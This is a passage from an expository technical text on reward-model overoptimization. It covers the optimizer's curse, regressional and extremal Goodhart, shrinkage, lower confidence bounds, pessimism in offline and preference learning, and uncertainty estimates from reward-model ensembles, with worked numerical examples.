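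accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√k) / π.

A reward model that ranks 65% of pairs correctly has a shrinkage factor of 0.21, one that ranks 75% correctly has 0.50, and one that ranks 90% correctly has 0.90. The accuracy must be measured against the true values. Measuring it against human annotators' choices makes the factor too small, because this counts some of the annotators' mistakes as the reward model's.

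### Protection against a wrong prior

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, propose a version for Meta, which runs thousands of randomized experiments on its products and tends to launch the changes that look best. They estimate one prior variance τ from past experiments and then adjust it for each new experiment according to its own result. With a prior mean of zero, the variance they use for an experiment with estimate x is (x² + τ)/4. An extreme result therefore widens its own prior, and the amount subtracted from x,

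4s²x / (x² + τ + 4s²),

falls towards zero as x grows. Under ordinary shrinkage the amount subtracted grows in proportion to x.

In simulations where the assumed normal prior was correct, ordinary shrinkage removed the selection bias completely, and no other method could be expected to beat it. It became less accurate when the assumed prior mean was wrong, and it could do worse than no correction when a few true effects were much larger than a normal distribution would predict. The hybrid method was less accurate than ordinary shrinkage when the prior was correct but did better in the other two cases.

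Another simulation tested hidden selection, where a company launches only changes that do well on two correlated measures but estimates the effect on just one of them. Ordinary shrinkage corrected far too much, because doing well on the second measure is evidence of a larger effect on the first. A developer who filters responses with a second model before taking the highest score is in the same position, because the proof covers only choices that depend on the scores used in the posterior.

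Mudd and colleagues also tested the corrections on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new participants, comparing each corrected estimate with the repeat result. Compared with the raw estimates, the average error was 12% lower with ordinary shrinkage and 21% lower with the hybrid method.

This is good evidence for using the method in product experiments, but the method suits reward models much less well. In the best-of-16 example, it would shrink the winning score from 2.50 to only 1.61, while the true value averages 1.25. In best-of-1,000, it would shrink the score from 4.58 to 3.88, while the true value averages 2.29. The method assumes that extreme results are probably real, which is reasonable when the error is an average over hundreds of participants and its size is known. With a reward model, an extreme score may instead come from an extreme error.

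### Regressional Goodhart

AI alignment researchers know the optimizer's curse as a form of Goodhart's law. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes several ways this happens and identifies one of them, *regressional Goodhart*, with the optimizer's curse. Regressional Goodhart arises whenever a measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. For example, height is correlated with basketball ability, but a coach who drafts players by height alone will get a team that plays less well than the general trend predicts.

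Replacing an unbiased estimate with a Bayes estimate removes the predictable disappointment. It sometimes leads to a better choice too, but not always, because the measure holds limited information. In one example where it does, each option's true value is standard normal, and the measure equals that value plus or minus 10 with equal probability. A measure of 9.5 almost certainly belongs to an option worth −0.5, and a measure of −9 to an option worth 1, so the Bayesian prefers the lower measure. Among 16 such options, choosing the highest measure gives the best of the roughly eight that happened to gain 10, with an average true value of about 1.4. Choosing the highest Bayes estimate gives the best of all 16, worth 1.77 on average. The ranking changes here even though the error has the same distribution for every option. Equal noise guarantees an unchanged ranking only when the noise also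 has a suitable shape, such as the normal distribution.

Demski and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, but they give two reasons why the Bayesian solution is often unavailable. First, it is frequently infeasible to compute. For a reward model, an exact posterior would average over every setting of millions or billions of weights that fits the human comparisons, which Bayesian reward models can only approximate. Second, a Bayes estimate is reliable only if the prior reflects the world well enough, and they doubt that any prior can account for the faults in a proposal optimized to look good under that same prior. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning produce responses of this kind.

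### Gold scores that rise and then fall

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to test regressional Goodhart. The smaller reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters and 90,000 training comparisons each. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues proved that if the gold score is normal and the reward model's error is independent of it and also normal, then

expected gold score = mean gold score + (score − mean gold score − mean error) · t² / (t² + s²),

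with t² as the variance of the gold scores and s² as the variance of the errors. This is the posterior mean with an allowance for errors that do not average zero. They showed that it also holds approximately for errors of other shapes, provided that the errors are small.

The formula predicts that the gold score rises along a straight line as the reward model's score rises. The slope may be disappointing, but it is never negative. In the experiments the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n the curves fitted

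gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning they fitted d(α − β log d). The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the later loss. In best-of-n the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a reward model of 12 million parameters, the highest-scoring of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was about a tornado, with a score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 the top-scoring response was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model had its own errors. Results for single questions were irregular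 like this, and the smooth rise and fall appeared only in averages over many questions.

Changing the prior cannot make the formula predict that expected true value falls as the score rises. With normal errors of equal variance, the slope of the posterior mean at any score is the posterior variance divided by s², whatever the shape of the prior. A variance cannot be negative, so the slope cannot be negative either. If expected true value does fall, the errors must break these assumptions. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors did not have the distribution they had assumed or another mechanism was at work.

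They attribute most of the fall to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimization moves the responses away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length, even where extra words no longer help. On this reading, regressional Goodhart accounts for α, making the gold score rise more slowly than the reward model's score, and extremal Goodhart accounts for β.

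The other experiments fit this division. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data raised the gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its reward-model score and its gold score was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model k times during optimization. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by β · d · log k, and the loss from regressional Goodhart does not change.

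In these experiments, the gold model and the smaller models came from the same family, and Gao and colleagues warn that errors in a purely synthetic setting may not resemble real ones. The experiments also leave out any difference between what annotators mark as better and what people want.

Wen and colleagues later found the same failure in some reward models and not in others. They trained ten models from Llama-3-instruct-8B on the same comparisons, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model as the gold standard for the other nine, which made 90 pairs. If only regressional Goodhart were at work, a reward model's accuracy would determine how much true value best-of-n gained for each extra point of score, but several pairs lay far from the predicted curve. The gold score hardly fell as n grew when the gold standard was the model trained on unaltered labels,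 but it fell clearly for nearly all the other models when the gold standard was the one trained on 15% reversed labels, even at similar accuracy. Neither accuracy nor the single shrinkage factor it implies was enough to tell the two cases apart.

### Unequal errors

Errors of unequal size are enough to make the expected true value rise and then fall as the score increases. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99% of responses and 3 for the other 1%, which are unusual in some way. The shrinkage factor is then 0.8 for ordinary responses and 0.1 for unusual ones. A developer who sees only the score has to average over both possibilities.

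| Score | Chance that the response is an unusual one | Expected true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1% | 1.58 |
| 3 | 8% | 2.24 |
| 4 | 49% | 1.82 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.65 |

A weak search returns ordinary responses with good scores. A stronger search increasingly returns unusual responses whose scores have large errors, and the true value of the selected response drops. No single shrinkage factor fits both kinds of response. A factor of 0.8 is right for scores up to about 2, but it shrinks a score of 5 only to 4.0, when the expected true value is 0.65. A factor small enough to correct a score of 5 would understate the value of almost every other response.

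The errors in the example average zero in both groups, which makes them easier to correct than the errors of real reward models. If a reward model tends to overrate long answers, its average error grows as optimization makes answers longer, and the shrinkage formula would need a different mean error for each length. Errors can also depend on the true value or be heavy-tailed within a single group.

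If the developer can tell which group each response belongs to, the ranking changes. An ordinary response with a score of 3 has an expected true value of 2.4, and an unusual one with a score of 5 has an expected true value of only 0.5. Shrinkage then picks the response with the lower score, as it should have done with the gold-coin boxes. This requires an error size for each response as well as a score.

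## Choosing a lower confidence bound and setting its size

A developer who knows the error size of each response's score can use it in several ways. Shrinkage combines it with a prior. A *lower confidence bound*, which needs no prior, is the score minus k times the reported uncertainty, and the true value should lie above this bound with a stated probability. A third method subtracts a multiple of the squared uncertainty, which is the variance of the error.

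### Three deductions for one pair of responses

Suppose that true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 3.0. The standard deviation of the score's error, or noise, is 0.5 for A and 2 for B.

| Rule | Value for A | Value for B | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 1.50 | 3.00 | B |
| Posterior mean | 1.20 | 0.60 | A |
| Score − 0.5 × noise | 1.25 | 2.00 | B |
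| Score − 2 × noise | 0.50 | −1.00 | A |
| Score − 0.25 × variance | 1.44 | 2.00 | B |
| Score − 0.5 × variance | 1.38 | 1.00 | A |

The lower confidence bound selects A only if k is greater than 1. At k = 1, both options have a bound of 1.0. The variance penalty selects A only if its weight is greater than 0.4. At 0.4, both options have a penalized value of 1.4. A developer has to choose k or the penalty weight, whereas the prior determines how much shrinkage deducts.

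With prior mean m, prior variance t² and noise standard deviation s, shrinkage lowers a score x by (x − m) · s² / (t² + s²). This deduction is 0.3 for A and 2.4 for B. A lower confidence bound that deducts ks can't match both with a single k, because k would have to be 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B. A penalty proportional to the variance s² can't match both either, because its weight would have to be 1.2 for A and 0.6 for B.

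The shrinkage deduction also grows with the score, while a penalty stays the same. If B scored 5.0 instead of 3.0, it would have the higher lower bound at k = 2 (1.0 against 0.5), but A would still have the higher posterior mean (1.2 against 1.0). Below the prior mean, shrinkage raises scores. If A scored −1.5 and B scored −1.6, their posterior means would be −1.2 and −0.32, so B would be the better choice. A lower bound would select A whatever the size of the penalty, because A has both the higher score and the smaller noise.

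### The variance penalty as risk aversion

A variance penalty describes someone who dislikes risk. Suppose that a person rates an outcome v as −exp(−v/β), so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. If v has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−v/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/2β²). This person would be equally happy with a certain outcome of

μ − σ²/(2β).

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the same formula by imagining an adversary who distorts the reward distribution to minimize the expected reward plus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original distribution. For a normal distribution, lowering the mean by d adds a penalty of βd²/(2σ²). The sum is smallest at d = σ²/β, where it is σ²/(2β) below the original mean. They propose using the KL coefficient from reinforcement learning as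 β, which would leave one fewer setting to choose, but note that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. In the example, a weight of 0.4 corresponds to β = 1.25.

The formula −β log(average of exp(−r/β)) combines the scores r that several reward models give one response. It approaches the average score as β goes to infinity and the lowest score as β goes to zero. Between these extremes, it is approximately the average minus the variance divided by 2β, and exactly that if the scores are normally distributed. When β is small, this approximation can fall below the lowest score, but the exact formula cannot.

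Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with a plus sign, μ + σ²/(2β), which rewards uncertainty. It comes from averaging the weights exp(r/β) that reinforcement learning gives to responses, instead of the rewards themselves. The sign depends on one's attitude to risk. Someone who wants to maximize expected true value minus the usual KL penalty needs neither version, because expected reward depends only on the mean of r.

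In both derivations, μ and σ² are the posterior mean and variance of the true value given the score. For A and B, the means are 1.2 and 0.6 and the variances are 0.2 and 0.8. A penalty on raw scores therefore roughly compensates for the missing shrinkage and also adds caution.

### What the bound guarantees

Let response i have score x(i), reported uncertainty u(i) and true value μ(i). Assume that every score lies within k · u(i) of the true value. The lower confidence bound is L(i) = x(i) − k · u(i). Call the response with the highest bound s and the truly best response b. Then

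μ(s) ≥ L(s) ≥ L(b) ≥ μ(b) − 2k · u(b).

The first inequality holds because no score exceeds its true value by more than k · u(i). The second holds because s has the highest bound. The third holds because the score of b is at most k · u(b) below its true value, and the bound subtracts another k · u(b).

The selected bound therefore never exceeds the true value of the selected response, and regret is at most 2k · u(b). The uncertainty of the other responses does not affect this limit, however many there are. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove this in a footnote to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and call the result folklore. The proof does not require a prior, a normal distribution or independence between errors.

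Selecting the highest raw score gives a weaker result. If s now stands for the response with the highest score, then

μ(s) ≥ x(s) − k · u(s) ≥ x(b) − k · u(s) ≥ μ(b) − k · u(b) − k · u(s).

If we select the response with the highest raw score, regret can be as large as k · (u(b) + u(s)), where u(b) is the uncertainty of the best response and u(s) is the uncertainty of the selected one. With k = 2 and u(b) = 0.5, selecting by the lower confidence bound limits regret to 2. Selecting by raw score raises the limit to 11 if the response with the highest score has an uncertainty of 5.

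The proof also works with any response i in place of b, which gives

regret ≤ μ(b) − μ(i) + 2k · u(i).

This helps when the reward model scores the best response unreliably. If that response has an uncertainty of 2 and k is 2, the first version allows regret of up to 8. If another response is only 0.3 worse than the best one and has an uncertainty of 0.25, regret is at most 1.3.

A single response can make the guarantee fail. If a response's score exceeds its true value by more than k times its reported uncertainty, its lower bound is also above the true value, and selection favours such responses.

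### Choosing k for n candidates

The assumption has to hold for all n candidates at once, so k must grow with n. For a normal error, the chance of missing by more than k standard deviations in either direction is at most exp(−k²/2). The chance that at least one of n scores misses by that much is at most n · exp(−k²/2), even if the errors are correlated. Setting this equal to an accepted failure probability δ gives

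k = √(2 ln(n/δ)).

| Candidates n | k from the formula, δ = 0.05 | k from exact normal probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.45 | 1.96 |
| 16 | 3.40 | 2.96 |
| 1,000 | 4.45 | 4.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.80 | 5.45 |

The formula is slightly too cautious for normal errors, but it also covers other errors with tails no heavier than normal. Accepting a higher risk of failure lowers k only a little. For 16 candidates, the formula still gives k = 2.63 at a failure probability of 50%.

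Other methods give much larger penalties. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) describes an earlier algorithm, FlatOPO, that sets the multiplier to √(5d ln(1/δ)), where d is the number of features that describe an option. With 16 unrelated options, each its own feature, the multiplier is 15.5 instead of 3.4.

The uncertainty estimate can also be too large. Hoeffding's bound uses only the range of possible outcomes. For an outcome between 0 and 1, it allows for a standard deviation of 0.5, so if the real one is 0.1, the penalty is five times too large. Bernstein bounds instead use the variance estimated from the data. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes the Hoeffding version as overly pessimistic and the Bernstein version as better adapted to the data.

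### Overcorrection on average

A bound meant to lie below nearly every true value must lie well below most of them. In the earlier best-of-n example, where true values and errors both have a variance of 1, the winner of 16 responses has an average score of 2.50 and an average true value of 1.25. With k = 3.40, its bound averages −0.90. The winner of 1,000 responses has an average true value of 2.29, and its bound averages 0.13 with k = 4.45. The deduction that would be right on average is 1.25 noise standard deviations for 16 responses and 2.29 for 1,000. A developer who reports the bound instead of the score as an estimate of quality therefore replaces an average overstatement of 1.25 with an understatement of 2.15 for 16 responses, and an overstatement of 2.29 with an understatement of 2.16 for 1,000.

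Some developers might compute posterior means first and then subtract a penalty for the remaining uncertainty. If the prior and the assumed error sizes are right, the posterior mean of the selected response already matches its true value on average, so there is no bias for the penalty to remove, though it can still change which response is selected.

Suppose that B scores 6.5, which gives it a posterior mean of 1.3 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.89. A still has a posterior mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.45. With a penalty of one posterior standard deviation, A's score is 0.75 and B's is 0.41, so A is selected. Choosing A over B lowers the expected true value by 0.1, but it also reduces the chance that the selected response is worse than an average one from 7% to 0.4%. That choice makes sense if bad responses do serious harm, but the reason for it is risk aversion.

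Petrik and colleagues object to penalizing posterior means for uncertainty when decisions are judged by regret. They treat the data as fixed and the true values as uncertain, and look for the choice whose regret stays below some level with high probability. They show that penalizing uncertainty can increase this regret even in very simple problems, because an uncertain option may turn out much better than expected.

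In the example with a score of 6.5, B's true value minus A's has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.0. With 95% probability, regret stays below 1.74 if the developer selects A and below 1.54 if the developer selects B. The uncertainty in the difference is the same for either choice, so only the posterior means matter. With two independent options, a penalty that changes the choice always raises this bound on regret. Petrik and colleagues propose minimizing bounds on regret directly and choosing at random among options with fixed probabilities, which spreads the risk. In their simulations, this had lower regret than penalty methods.

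### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Most of the theory behind uncertainty penalties comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, where an algorithm learns how to act from a fixed set of past records, such as medical histories, and cannot try anything new. Researchers in this field call the penalty *pessimism*. When an algorithm can collect new data, the usual advice is instead to add a bonus to uncertain options, because trying one yields information about it.

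Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, start with a *bandit*, in which the algorithm chooses one action and receives a reward. It estimates each action's value by averaging that action's recorded rewards, then chooses the action with the highest estimate. As in the proof of the optimizer's curse, the average regret is at most the average overstatement of the chosen action's value. Jin and colleagues call this overstatement *spurious correlation*, since the same data determine both the error and the choice. It is largest when the records cover some actions poorly. Suppose that 100 actions are all worth zero and single rewards have a standard deviation of 1. If the records contain 100 trials of each of the first 99 actions and one trial of the last, the last action has the highest average about 40% of the time.

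This gets worse in problems with many steps, because the algorithm estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best action at the next step. An overestimate at a late step therefore raises the estimates at earlier steps. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty Γ at each one. Γ must exceed the estimation error for all situations, actions and steps at once, with probability at least 1 − ξ. When it does, the loss compared with the best policy is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. For a single step, this is the guarantee of 2k · u(b).

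The result holds even if the records don't cover every action. If they cover the best policy's path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded sequences. Jin and colleagues also prove that when rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than factors that grow with the number of features and steps. In this setting the penalty is large for actions whose features are rare in the records. The theorem leaves a constant in the penalty's multiplier unspecified, so it gives the shape of the penalty but not a size that can be used directly.

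A pessimistic policy avoids regions with uninformative data even if the true value there is high (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Pessimism is still standard. For example, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) introduce offline reinforcement learning with the lower confidence bound for bandits in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

### When the highest score does as well or better

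Xiao and colleagues studied bandits where each option i has n(i) recorded outcomes, and compared rules that add α/√n(i) to each option's average. A negative α gives a lower confidence bound, zero gives the plain average and a positive α gives an upper confidence bound. They proved that, for α up to the usual size in either direction, all these rules have worst-case regret within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Worst-case regret therefore gives no reason to prefer a lower confidence bound.

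On particular problems the rules differ a lot. Xiao and colleagues' regret limits suggest when each works well:

- A lower confidence bound needs one good option with many records.
- An upper confidence bound needs a good option such that every worse option has many records.
- The plain average needs both, in the sense that the good option and all the worse ones have many records.

The condition for the lower confidence bound is usually the easiest to meet. If chance decides which m of n options have many records, the limit for the lower confidence bound is better than the limit for the upper one with a probability of at least 1 − m!(n − m)!/n!. This minimum is 50% when one of two options has many records, and over 99.99% when eight of 16 do. In simulations with two options, each confidence bound was the best rule for half of the problems. As the number of options grew, the lower bound soon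 became the best rule for nearly all problems. It was not the best rule in simulations with 100 options when the records mostly left out the best options.

The same pattern appears in best-of-n when some responses resemble A and others resemble B. Suppose that true values again have mean 0 and variance 1, and that half of the responses have noise 0.5 and the other half have noise 2. The table gives the average true value of the selected response, with k set by the formula for n candidates.

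| Rule | One precise and one noisy response | Eight precise and eight noisy responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest raw score | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Highest lower confidence bound | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Highest posterior mean | 0.40 | 1.31 |

With two responses, k is 2.72, and the rule picks the noisy response only if its raw score is at least 4.1 points higher than the precise one's. This happens only 5% of the time, so the rule almost always picks the precise response, whether it is good or bad. With 16 responses, a noisy response has the highest raw score 86% of the time, and there are enough precise responses to include a good one. The penalty then recovers almost all of the gain that shrinkage would give.

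Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that if scores are normally distributed and incorrect answers have a large enough variance, incorrect answers can dominate the selection even though their average score is lower. For example, if correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones score 0 with a standard deviation of 2, then with four of each, the highest incorrect score already exceeds the highest correct one on average. An uncertainty penalty helps here only if the reported uncertainty is higher for the incorrect answers.

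Xiao and colleagues also proved that for any reasonable rule, there is a problem where it does far worse than some other reasonable rule. They then found a criterion that favours pessimism, which divides the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. On this measure, the lower confidence bound is within a logarithmic factor of optimal, while the plain average and the upper confidence bound can be arbitrarily worse. The criterion gives less weight to regret when the data contain little information about the best option, which is where pessimism does badly. Someone who expects the best responses to be unlike anything in the training data therefore has no reason to accept it.

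The case for a lower confidence bound weakens further if more data will arrive. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) considers algorithms that start from old records and then continue to interact. Upper confidence bounds match the best possible worst-case regret in this setting. Lower confidence bounds can do poorly when the best option has the fewest records and all the others have known rewards, because a pessimistic rule may never try the best one. A developer who sends selected responses to annotators and retrains the reward model is also starting from old records and collecting new ones. In best-of-n with a fixed reward model, the developer learns nothing from selecting an uncertain response.

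### Pessimism in preference learning

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied the theory to reward models trained on human comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of a prompt and response, such as a language model's final internal state, and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their algorithm finds the weights that make the annotators' choices most probable, draws a confidence region around them and rates each policy by the lowest expected reward it gets under any weights in that region.

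In one constructed problem with four possible responses, choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, for any number of comparisons N above one. Choosing by the lower confidence bound makes the loss shrink in proportion to 1/√N, provided the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's responses.

Comparisons determine only differences between scores. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same in both, so no number of comparisons between them reveals its weight, and the uncertainty about either response's absolute score is unbounded even though the uncertainty about the difference is small. They therefore measure uncertainty relative to a reference point, and suggest using the most common feature values in the data. A penalty based on uncertainty about absolute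 scores might include uncertainty about a part of the score that all the candidates share.

Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable for neural networks. They regard the KL penalty in InstructGPT as an approximate form of pessimism, since it keeps the language model near text that the comparisons cover. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, that penalty worked much like early stopping, which offers little support for the idea that it does more than limit optimization.

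The KL penalty may still reduce the need for a separate uncertainty penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that with this penalty, optimizing the raw estimates gives guarantees of the same order as those of earlier methods that used optimism or pessimism. This is because the KL penalty limits how far the ideal policy can move from the starting model. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the KL penalty has weight β, no response becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as before. With R = 1, this factor is 2.7 for β = 1 but about 22,000 for β = 0.1, so the limit loosens quickly as β gets smaller.

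*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The change in a response's log probability acts as its score, so the same problem arises. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) divide the comparisons into separate parts and train one model on each. They adjust the models' probabilities to make them comparable, take the lowest one for each response, and rescale these values to add up to one, so a response becomes likely only if all the models give it a relatively high probability.

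Their guarantee depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy π*, measured by the sum over responses of π*(y)² / π_data(y), where π_data is the source of the responses in the data. If π* always gives one response, and that response makes up 10% of the data, the sum is 10. Guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the largest value of this sum over all policies. If another response makes up only 0.01% of the data, that value is at least 10,000. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO had comparable guarantees but required knowing how the data were produced, which developers often don't know when the responses come from other companies' models.

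The proof treats prompts and responses as entries in a finite table, and its upper bound on the loss grows with the number of possible responses. Language models have so many possible responses that the bound is too loose to indicate much about their actual loss. The recommended number of models is the smallest that ensures pessimism, because each extra model leaves less data for the others. With 1,000 prompts, 100 responses to each and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 67 models. In the paper's experiments, two or three models worked best, so the gains over DPO are better evidence for the method than for the theorem.

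To motivate pessimism, Barla and colleagues compare two responses with nearly the same estimated reward but very different uncertainty, and call the less uncertain one the more reasonable choice. Shrinkage leads to the same choice if both scores are above the prior mean. If both are below it, the less certain response has the higher expected value, as in the example where A scored −1.5 and B −1.6.

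*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) varies the amount of pessimism from prompt to prompt. It selects one of n responses at random, giving higher-scoring responses a higher probability. Exponential weights, exp(r/λ) for a score r, behave much like best-of-n, while weights proportional to the score are more cautious. For scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the first response is 55 times as likely as the second under exponential weights and 1.8 times as likely under proportional weights.

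In Hsu and colleagues' analysis, the cautious weights work better when many responses score close to the maximum (a heavy tail), and exponential weights work better when high scores are rare. Their method estimates the shape of the tail from each prompt's highest scores and chooses weights between these two extremes. They tested it on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 responses. Accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy with the cautious weights stopped improving early. With their method, accuracy peaked higher than with the cautious weights and did not fall afterwards. They warn that the tail estimate is unreliable with fewer than about 50 responses.

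Best-of-Tails does not use an uncertainty estimate for each response. It spreads the selection over more candidates, but a higher score always gets a higher weight, so B would remain more likely than A. The same tail shape can also come from many excellent responses or from many mediocre ones that the reward model overrates. Ranking A above B requires an estimate of how unreliable each score is, which a reward model that produces one number per response does not provide.

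## Estimating uncertainty with several reward models

A developer can estimate how unreliable a score is by training several reward models for the same task, scoring each response with all of them, and using the spread of the scores as the uncertainty estimate. Researchers call the group an *ensemble* and its models *members*. An ensemble is a small sample of the many reward models that training for the same task could have produced.

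### How members come to differ

Reward models trained identically would produce identical scores, so something in their training has to vary. The simplest choice is the random seed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The seed changed only the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data.

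A developer can also train each reward model on different data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained each ensemble member on a random selection of about half of the comparisons, counting each one twice. Coste and colleagues decided against this because reward models perform worse with less data.

The option that takes the most compute is to vary the pretraining, the stage in which the underlying language model learns from web text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five small language models from scratch and built a reward model on each. In best-of-n on summaries, choosing by the average score of these five reward models beat the starting model 90% of the time, against 87.3% for five reward models that shared the same pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

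Ensemble members can also share most of their weights. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the sizes of three designs. M is the number of parameters in the language model, L the number in a scoring layer, and A the number in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a large network with little compute.

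| Design | Parameters for K members |
| --- | --- |
| Separate reward models | K(M + L) |
| One shared network, separate scoring layers | M + KL |
| One shared network, separate adapters and scoring layers | M + KL + KA |

Separate scoring layers cost almost nothing, but Zhang and colleagues warn that sharing the whole network may leave the members too similar.

### Disagreement and noisy judgements

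A reward model may predict a preference of 50% because annotators are split between the responses. This uncertainty is *aleatoric*, and more comparisons would not change the prediction. The model may also predict 50% because the comparisons contain too little information about such responses. More data would reduce this *epistemic* uncertainty.

Many settings of a reward model's weights fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well. These settings make similar predictions on text like the training data but can differ on other text. Each member of the ensemble has one of these settings, so disagreement between members is a sign that the comparisons did not determine the reward.

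The two kinds of uncertainty add up. If p is a member's predicted probability that people prefer the first response, and p̄ is the average over members, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The left side is the variance of a single human choice as the ensemble predicts it. If five members all predict 50%, the equation is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, and all the uncertainty is about the annotators. If they predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, it is 0.25 = 0.17 + 0.08, and the 0.08 is uncertainty about the reward. A penalty should depend on the second term, because when people are evenly split between two responses, either one is an equally good choice.

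Disagreement among the reward models does not reveal an error that they all make, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that such an error cannot be detected from the scores alone.

### Combining the scores

Suppose that five reward models score responses A and B from the previous section as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
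| Response A | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Response B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

With r₁ to r_K as the scores for one response, the usual quantities are

mean r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

variance s² = [(r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²] / (K − 1).

The standard deviation s is 0.5 for A and 2 for B, as before. (Coste and colleagues divide by K instead of K − 1, which makes the variance a fifth smaller for five members.) The next table gives the value of each response under five rules. The last two columns show the values after adding 3 to both of Model 1's scores.

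| Rule | A | B | A, Model 1 shifted | B, Model 1 shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, r̄ | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.10 | 3.60 |
| Median | 1.50 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Mean minus standard deviation, r̄ − 2s | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.76 | 1.32 |
| Mean minus variance, r̄ − 0.5s² | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 2.95 |

Without the shift, the mean and the median select B and the three cautious rules select A. The minimum needs no weight, but it becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

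### Removing the arbitrary constant

Shifting Model 1's rewards makes all three cautious rules select B, although the responses have not changed. The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the constant each member adds to its rewards for a prompt, so this constant can differ between members. The mean still ranks the responses correctly because the shift raises both mean rewards by the same amount, but the minimum and the spread become meaningless.

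Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a term to the loss for each pair:

−log P(chosen over rejected) + η · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))².

Adding a constant C to both scores leaves the first part unchanged and moves the sum in the second part by 2C. The loss is lowest when the two scores lie symmetrically around zero, so every member ends up with the same constant. The weight η has to be small because if A beats B and B beats C, both pairs can be symmetrical only if A and C have the same score, which contradicts the ranking. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, trains its ensembles with the same term.

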